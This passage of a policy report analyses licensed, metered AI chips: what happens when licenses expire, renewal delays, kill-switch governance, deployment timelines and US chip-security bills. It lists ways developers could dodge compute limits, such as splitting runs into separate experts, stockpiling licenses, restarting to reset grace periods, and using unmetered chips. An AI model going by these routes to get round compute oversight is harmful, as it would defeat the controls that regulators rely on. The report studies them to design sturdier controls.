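A developer could also obey every limit on individual runs and combine the results afterward. Petrie and colleagues use the example of a mixture of experts, a system that sends each input to one or more of several specialized networks. A developer could train ten such networks separately with 10^25 operations each, then add a program that chooses between them. Because the networks hardly need to communicate during training, link limits wouldn't prevent this. Each network would have its own log, and nothing would connect the logs.

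The combined system would probably be weaker than a single model trained with 10^26 operations, because each expert is smaller. To make such systems harder to hide, Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers report basic facts about their runs, including what each model is for. A regulator could then look for many similar runs happening at the same time. Guarantee processors could also require proof that a question came directly from a person, so that one network couldn't secretly pass its output to another.

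A developer can also use large amounts of computing to generate training data rather than to adjust a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that link limits wouldn't slow this work, because each pod can generate text on its own and send it out at low speed. The counting log would include this computing, provided the text reached the training chips through interlocks.

Owners who can move model weights to chips outside the system could train them further there or merge several models into one. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to improve a model more than a tenfold increase in computation would, and they suggest setting limits conservatively to allow for it. An authorizer worried about models trained with 10^26 operations might then restrict the release of any model trained with more than 10^25, which would also affect many developers who never intended to train their models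 further.

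## What happens when a license runs out

Petrie's firmware design halts a chip that has no license left. This is simple and strict, but it also stops the chip of an honest owner whose next license is late. Other designs let a chip do some work without a license. However, the chip can't distinguish a late license from a theft, so a thief can do the same work as an honest owner.

### Halting, slowing down or disconnecting

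An immediate halt loses any results still in the chip's memory. Developers save copies of a large training run regularly, so they would normally lose only the work since the last copy.

The chip could instead allow some time to save work before it halts. Ten minutes at two billion cycles a second is 1.2 × 10^12 cycles, about 0.1% of a 10^15-cycle license, so the authorizer gives away very little. The extra time has to be a fixed number of cycles, because if the chip waited for the owner's software to report that it had finished saving, the owner could write software that never reported it. Many owners wouldn't need the extra time, since software that can read the remaining allowance can save the work before the allowance reaches zero.

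A third option is to let the chip keep running, but more slowly. According to Ansari, the licensing scheme in RAND's 2024 paper would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its license expires.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated slowing down an A100 by restricting its memory system. Cutting the cache that the chip's cores share to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80%. Making the same cache take eight times as long to respond slowed answer generation by about as much. Each change had almost no effect on the other task, so a chip would need both changes to slow both tasks. The simulations covered only running finished models, not training them. Training, like prompt processing, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so the prompt results are probably the better guide to it.

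Ma and Forzani object to shutting a chip down completely because that also stops harmless work. In their simulations, most of the six programs unrelated to language models slowed down much less than the AI work did, whereas turning off cores slowed nearly everything. A selective slowdown would help the owner of a machine used for both AI and other work, but not a data center that only runs AI.

An 80% cut is also too mild for many licensing purposes. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second take about 12 days to do 10^25 operations. At 20% speed they take 58 days, and at 1% more than three years. An authorizer worried about a forbidden training run would want something close to RAND's figure. At that speed, a legitimate developer could save work and test software but do little else. The chip should also count its unlicensed work and include it in the usage report.

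If an expired chip lost only its fast links to other chips, its owner could still run any model that fits on one chip. A thief who rents out stolen chips for running small models would hardly be affected. The limit on link speed would also have to be very low to stop chips from training a model together. Ansari describes a proposal to hold traffic outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte a second. That is 80 times the speed of the internet connection Rahman assumed for a whole site of 16 H100s in a hidden training run.

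The last option is a grace period, in which the chip keeps working normally for a fixed time after its license ends.

| Response | What a legitimate user loses | What an unlicensed user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | All further work, and anything not yet saved | Copies saved earlier |
| Halt after saving | All further work | An up-to-date copy, and a few minutes of chip time |
| Speed reduced to 1% | Almost all useful work | The equivalent of 100 chips for every 10,000 |
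| Reduced links | Work that needs several chips | Full use of each chip alone, and perhaps slow shared training |
| Grace period | Nothing, if the new license arrives in time | Full use of the chip until the period ends |

### How Nvidia's virtual GPU licenses expire

Nvidia already sells virtual GPU software that combines reduced speed with a grace period. The software lets virtual machines (simulated computers running on a shared physical one) use a GPU, and each machine borrows a license from a server when it starts.

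Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes the rules for an older version of the software, aimed mainly at graphics users. A machine without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The software then limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its chips. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working.

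NVIDIA says that with its current product for computing, a machine that has never obtained a license has 20 minutes before its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server has seven days by default. Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid license.

A compute license could use the same distinction, since a customer who had a license last week is more likely to have a network problem than one who never had a license. But Nvidia designed these rules for paying customers and enforces them in software. For some uses, it relies only on the customer's contract. In the older guide, the 20 minutes begin when the machine starts, so a user could apparently get another 20 by restarting it. Someone training a model could save their progress and restart three times an hour.

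An AI chip would need a stricter grace period. It could allow one per license, record its use in protected memory, and deduct the extra cycles from the next license. An honest owner who renews would then get no extra cycles overall, and a thief would get only one extension. The authorizer would still have to assume that a seven-day grace period adds seven days to every license.

### When 1% of the chips run out early

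A late license can do far more damage in a large training run than on a single chip. Suppose 10,000 chips start a run together, each with five licenses of 10^15 cycles. At two billion cycles a second, the five licenses last 28.9 days, and the next batch is due on day 28. Halfway through the first license, an electrical fault restarts 100 of the chips. Each of these chips loses the rest of that license, or 2.9 days of work, and so runs out on day 26, two days before the next batch is due.

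In ordinary training the chips exchange results at every step, so the other 9,900 have to wait two days as well.

| | Loss during the two-day wait |
|---|---|
| The 100 expired chips | 4,800 chip-hours |
| The whole run | 480,000 chip-hours |
| Allowance used by the 9,900 waiting chips | About 3,400 licenses' worth of cycles |

The last loss occurs because a cycle counter keeps running while a chip waits. A meter that counted operations would avoid most of it.

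The developer might try to continue without the expired chips, but large models are often split across groups of chips that can't work if one is missing. If the 100 chips are scattered at random among groups of 128, about 72% of the groups contain at least one of them. With groups of eight, only 8% do. A developer with spare licensed chips could swap them in, although that also takes time.

Licenses can run out at different times on different chips even when no chip is faulty. A chip whose clock runs 1% faster than the others uses up each license about 80 minutes sooner, which adds up to nearly seven hours over five licenses.

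Renewals should therefore overlap. If the next batch had arrived on day 20, even the restarted chips would have had six days of work left. Petrie recommends storing several licenses on each chip for this reason. In his off-switch design, a new license adds to whatever allowance remains, so the owner can top it up before it reaches zero.

Overlap also gives the owner time to correct mistakes. If each renewal had a 0.01% chance of failing, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in each round. The chip should check a new license when it arrives. In the basic firmware procedure, it checks the new license only when the old one is exhausted, which is too late to request a replacement without stopping.

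### When renewal fails

Petrie offers two remedies for a broken connection: licenses that last for days, and backup channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These work well for a local fault but don't help if the authorizer itself is offline.

Nvidia says each customer can run up to nine license servers on its own premises. One issues licenses while the others stand by, and if it fails, the standby server that has been running longest takes over. Machines without a network can use a license file stored locally. An authorizer could similarly run several signing sites, but it couldn't safely give a signing server to the owner that the server is meant to control. It could give the owner a stock of signed licenses instead, but then a refusal to issue more would take longer to have an effect.

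Licenses that depend on the date can also fail because of mismatched clocks. NVIDIA warns that a machine can't obtain a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, which often happens when one of them fails to adjust for daylight saving time. Licenses measured in cycles avoid this problem.

Losing the signing keys is much worse than a temporary outage, because longer licenses only delay when every chip stops. Petrie recommends distributed backups of the keys and suggests strict physical access controls wherever they are kept. If every copy were destroyed, the manufacturer of chips using the firmware design could release firmware containing a new public key, but owners would have to install it. The main off-switch design has no such remedy because its public keys are part of the circuit.

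A single authority that doesn't respond can also block renewals, unless the others can sign without it. Ansari lists this among the open questions about shared control of training runs.

Some users, such as a hospital that relies on an AI system, can't safely stop even for a day. Petrie and colleagues would let every chip fall back on a minimal set of rules, even without a license. A service that can work within those rules could keep running, but a large model that needs many chips at full speed might not.

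### How long a refusal takes to work

A chip receives no new license during an outage or after the authorizer refuses to renew. Any stock of licenses that lets an honest owner keep working through an outage also lets a dishonest owner keep working after a refusal.

If each license lasts L days and a busy chip has S unused licenses stored, then

guaranteed protection from an outage = S × L

longest delay before a refusal takes effect = (S + 1) × L

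The extra L in the second line accounts for the license already in use, which may have just started. On average that license is half used, so the average delay is (S + ½) × L.

The table's figures are for chips that work constantly. The last column is for 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilization.

| License length | Average delay, none stored | Longest delay, none stored | Longest delay, one stored | Longest delay, three stored | Operations possible in the longest delay, none stored |
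|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| One month (30 days) | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| One year | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 1.3 × 10^26 |

With monthly licenses, the owner of these chips could complete a run at the EU's threshold after the authorizer refused to renew. With yearly licenses, the owner could exceed the limit in the revoked US rule. Yearly licenses might still be useful against theft, since they would eventually make a stolen chip worthless, but they would be almost useless in a crisis.

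Several short licenses are better than one long one. To guarantee a week's protection from outages, an authorizer could let each chip store one seven-day license, but a refusal to issue more could then take up to 14 days to take effect. Storing seven one-day licenses would give the same protection, and a refusal would take effect within eight days. However, daily licenses need far more space in the chip's record of used licenses than most fuse-based designs could provide.

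#### Stockpiled licenses

These delays grow if owners save licenses. Suppose an authorizer issues every chip a 30-day license each month, but the chips are busy only half the time. After a year, each chip has about six unused licenses. If the authorizer then stops issuing them, the chips can run continuously for another 180 days. At 40% utilization, 10,000 chips could do 6 × 10^25 operations in that time.

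The authorizer can't reliably cancel licenses it has already issued, because an owner can block any "stop" signal, so it has to keep owners from stockpiling them. If it required an attestation, as Petrie suggests, and sent a new license only when the chip had none in reserve, a busy chip could run for at most two license lengths after the authorizer stopped issuing them. A chip that worked half the time could make the same licenses last twice as long, but it couldn't do more work with them.

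An expiry date on each license would also prevent long-term stockpiling. But it would require a secure clock in the chip, and an honest owner would lose licenses that went unused during a slow month.

### License refusal in the 2026 shutdown debate

After a series of AI incidents in mid-2026, US lawmakers proposed requiring "kill switches" that could quickly interrupt a dangerous system. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that such a switch could disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data center, and that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that will stop the incident.

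An authorizer can target refusals fairly precisely because each license names a chip. But it has to know which chips are involved, and a refusal takes effect only when a chip's current license runs out. Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing a "controllable pause button", which is accurate only if everyone understands that the pause may begin days or months after the refusal. The hardware adds little delay, since in Ma and Forzani's simulations a chip settled at its lower speed within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

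Cutting the electricity may not be faster. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it quickly enough. Officials might also struggle to find the right building. Even after a cut, on-site backup power could keep the chips running, as it did in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connection.

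Backup power doesn't extend a license, and an authorizer can refuse to renew a chip's license without knowing where the chip is. Refusal is therefore better suited to an uncooperative owner or missing chips than to an AI system causing harm within hours. A cooperative owner can switch the machines off.

### Who controls renewal

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that the proposals don't make clear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover, or when it would be justified. Licenses raise the same questions more often, because the authorizer makes a decision at every renewal.

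Whoever can refuse a license has power over everyone who needs one. A government could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to extract concessions from another country, and the threat alone might be enough. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find such concentrated power unacceptable. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that too much control over chips could hold back legitimate business and restrict personal freedom.

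Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEG would partly protect against a body targeting a rival, because the rules would generally be the same for everyone. Tightening a rule to hurt one rival would hurt everybody else too. Individual licenses remove much of that protection, since the authorizer can refuse one owner and renew the rest.

Requiring several signers doesn't prevent abuse if each can block a renewal. Petrie and colleagues also mention a system that accepts a license from any one of several governments. That would protect users from a single hostile government, but a refusal would work only if every government agreed to it, so the most lenient would effectively set the policy. A majority rule is probably the best compromise, though it doesn't protect an owner whom most of the governments dislike.

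Published rules would help owners and outsiders recognize an unfair refusal to renew a license. They could list the permitted grounds, such as missing chips or a failed inspection, and require the authorizer to give its reasons. The rules would have little force unless a court or other independent body could order a renewal. Even then, the order would work only if the authorizer complied, because the chip accepts only a valid signature.

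Default renewal would shift the burden further onto those who want to stop the chips. The authorities could sign licenses in advance and leave them with an independent body, which would release them on schedule unless a majority voted to stop. If the voters deadlocked or didn't respond, the chips would keep running. However, someone could steal the stored licenses, and if the body released them too early, it would create the stockpile that the authorizer is trying to prevent.

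An appeal is useful only if the owner can keep operating long enough to win it. With one-day licenses and none in reserve, every chip would stop before most courts could hold a hearing. The authorizer could issue short temporary licenses during an appeal in ordinary cases, such as paperwork disputes, and refuse them immediately only in cases of stolen chips or serious danger. Someone would still have to decide which cases were serious, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how independent countries would share that decision.

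## What it would take to put metered chips into use

Most parts of a license meter are already in data centers. Nvidia's H100 has performance counters, secure boot, rollback protection and attestation. It lacks the logic to subtract a count from a signed allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Any scheme also needs an authorizer to sign the licenses.

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness, which means that it lacks a working prototype. Ansari relied on published work, so an unannounced prototype at a chip company wouldn't have changed the rating. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari also found that, among 20 mechanisms, the ones that treaties need most, including metering, are the least developed.

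Related work has gone further. Besides the flexHEG prototype that measures power, Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing software in 2025 to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. The software relies on trusted execution environments, so the physical attacks that researchers published later that year are a serious problem if the hardware's owner is the suspect.

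### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia program, is probably the closest thing to a usage report now in commercial use. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips at several sites. It now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The program uses server readings and message delays to check whether chips are at their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

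On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programs. As part of the expansion, "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that the location the software reports is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

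Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but doesn't license them. Cloud companies also have to deploy it themselves, so a company with something to hide might leave out some servers or alter their readings. Nvidia can insist on the software because these companies want to keep buying its chips, but it has no such leverage over smugglers. Still, the program could give Nvidia and its customers useful practice in collecting reports from many chips, which any licensing scheme would also require.

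### How long each version would take

The published timelines range from three months to eight years, mostly because they measure different things. The table shows when each version might be in use if work began in January 2027.

| Version | Estimate | In use by | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware meter | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, about a year to deploy | Early 2028 | The chips already have the necessary security features, and the chipmaker cooperates |
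| Hardened hardware | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Mid-2032 to early 2035 | Leading chip companies do the work |
| Built-in guarantee hardware | 1 to 4 years to add to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older chips | Late 2030 to late 2034 | Total computing power keeps growing quickly |

Petrie's estimate of six months for the firmware covers the engineering but not the time needed to set up an authorizer or pass a law. He made it without access to the chips' internal designs and called it rough. In 2026, two years after he published it, Ansari still rated metering as a research project. If Petrie's estimate is even roughly right, the main obstacle is probably that no chipmaker has had a strong enough reason to do the work.

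The second estimate comes from the 2024 CNAS report, as Ansari relays it. The third is Petrie and Aarne's. They took the replacement time from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and counted from the launch of a new generation of chips. The design time is a rougher guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. Aarne worked on both hardware estimates, so their similarity adds little reason to believe them.

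Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using them well after that. A manufacturer that started now would finish the design around the end of 2027 at the earliest. Metering in the data centers of the late 2020s would therefore have to rely on firmware or on hardware added after manufacture.

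#### Adding a meter to chips already sold

A firmware update could reach older chips, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests requiring owners by law to do so where possible. Otherwise, the US government could make the update a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, or the manufacturer could require it for the warranty. These incentives should work on a large cloud company but would do little to persuade someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty to lose and no plans to apply for approval.

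The alternative is to attach a guarantee processor to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and a processor could plug into one of these. Like replacing the network card, this would reduce the need for the chipmaker's help, which matters if governments agree on a treaty at short notice.

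A meter added to a chip is easier to remove than one built into it, so it would need an enclosure that owners can't open without being detected. Somebody would also have to track each chip from the factory until its meter is installed, because a chip that went missing on the way would never get one.

### Older chips and manufacturers outside the scheme

Suppose every new chip has a meter from some date onward, and nobody retires or updates the old ones. The unmetered share of the world's computing power after t years is then

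unmetered share = 1 / (1 + g)^t

where g is the yearly growth in total computing power.

| Years since the change | Share without meters if the total doubles every year | Share without meters if it grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 6% | 26% |

This is why Petrie and Aarne say their estimate would be longer if growth slowed, and why it is about frontier development, where a developer needs far more computing power each year to keep up. Old chips become too few to matter there, but they can still do as much work as before.

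For a fixed legal limit, the number of operations unmetered chips can perform matters more than their share of the world's computing power. If the old stock were equivalent to one million H100s, someone who gathered 5% of it could complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40% utilization, however many metered chips the rest of the world bought. Within several years, licensing new chips could therefore keep an unlicensed developer away from the frontier, but a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations would stay within reach of unmetered chips until enough of them wore out.

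Manufacturers outside the scheme cause a more lasting gap. If they supplied 10% of new computing power each year, the unmetered share would settle near 10% instead of falling toward zero. It might well rise above that, since buyers who disliked licenses would have a reason to switch to those manufacturers. Ansari warns that the dominance of a few companies in chip manufacturing is coming to an end, and that developing and deploying the meters could take about as long as that dominance has left.

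Restricting the machines that make chips could slow the growth of outside suppliers. The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills now before Congress, would limit sales and servicing of equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators softened the servicing rules from a complete ban to a requirement that companies get US permission to service restricted tools in China. These controls might give licensing more time, but they could also push China to develop its own equipment faster.

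### Objections from manufacturers and buyers

#### Backdoors and new weaknesses

Nvidia made the best-known objection in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* It argued that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

It is fair to call a license check a kind of kill switch, since someone other than the owner can stop the chip by withholding a signature. It isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because the owner knows it is there, the manufacturer can publish how it works, and in the stored-license design nobody needs a remote connection to the chip. The security objection also has some force, because chips without license checks don't face the danger of someone destroying the authorizer's keys. Backup keys and multiple signers would only reduce that danger.

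#### Designs that outsiders can't check

A promise that a chip has no hidden functions is hard to verify when the chip's design is secret. Petrie and Aarne therefore include outside verification among their requirements, along with the absence of surveillance backdoors and deliberate security flaws.

Spreading the guarantee hardware throughout an accelerator would make it harder to disable, but also harder to audit and less portable to other chips. The proposed compromise is to put the guarantee processor in a separate block on the chip and publish that block's design. This seems sensible, although auditors would still need a way to check that the secret part of the chip can't bypass the block or spy on the owner.

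#### Foreign distrust

A foreign buyer might suspect a hidden function even if there is none. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A year later, when US lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defense bill, Beijing called American chip restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

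The usual reply is that a buyer may prefer a licensed chip to no chip, and the chipmaker would gain a sale. According to Faisal, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips alone.

US policy is moving away from such a bargain. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Unless the final text makes an exception for chips with license checks, adding the checks would not allow Nvidia to sell those chips in China, and the company would lose one of its best reasons to develop the checks.

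#### Cost

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1–2%, rising to 20% if political or company leaders strongly support the scheme. For a $1 billion data center, that is $10–20 million normally and $200 million with strong support. These are guesses at what owners might tolerate, not estimates of what the hardware would cost.

A firmware meter would probably be near the bottom of the cost range because it needs no new parts. Sealed enclosures would cost more, especially if they made repairs slower. Whether the cost is acceptable also depends on who pays it. A manufacturer might object to even a 1% increase if its competitors didn't have to add the same hardware.

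### What the Chip Security Act would require

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, is the closest Congress has come to requiring security features on AI chips. It deals with smuggling, so it mainly covers where exported chips end up. It doesn't call for counting operations or for licenses that expire.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Within a year of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".

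In the bill, "mechanism" covers software, firmware and hardware, but also physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, with the Commerce Department choosing among them. A company might therefore comply without changing its chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, which would give owners time to move or replace chips beforehand. That is a weakness, though the department could presumably ask for surprise visits.

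The requirement also covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and by Ansari's assessment, on-chip metering would have trouble meeting that test. It applies only to chips abroad, so it wouldn't cover American developers' data centers in the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place.

The bill is likely to pass in some form. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for adding the chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days, so the provisions may differ from the March version.

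#### Whether tracking is feasible

The industry has given mixed signals about whether it could comply. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

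Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. But his account became more believable at the end of the month, when Nvidia decided to make foreign neoclouds use its own tracking software. This doesn't mean that Nvidia considers metered licenses feasible, since estimating a chip's location from message delays is much easier than making the chip stop when its owner wants it to keep running.

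Location checks also don't detect Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries over the internet, because the chips never leave their approved location. The AI Overwatch Act tries to address this problem. An authorizer could refuse to renew the chips' licenses if it found out who was renting them.

How much the Chip Security Act helps licensing will probably depend on which option the Commerce Department picks. If the department requires chips to sign their responses to location checks, manufacturers will have to maintain secure device keys and records of which key belongs to which chip, and a licensing scheme could use both. If it requires only inventories and site visits, inspectors may get better at finding missing chips, but manufacturers will have little reason to add anything to the chips.
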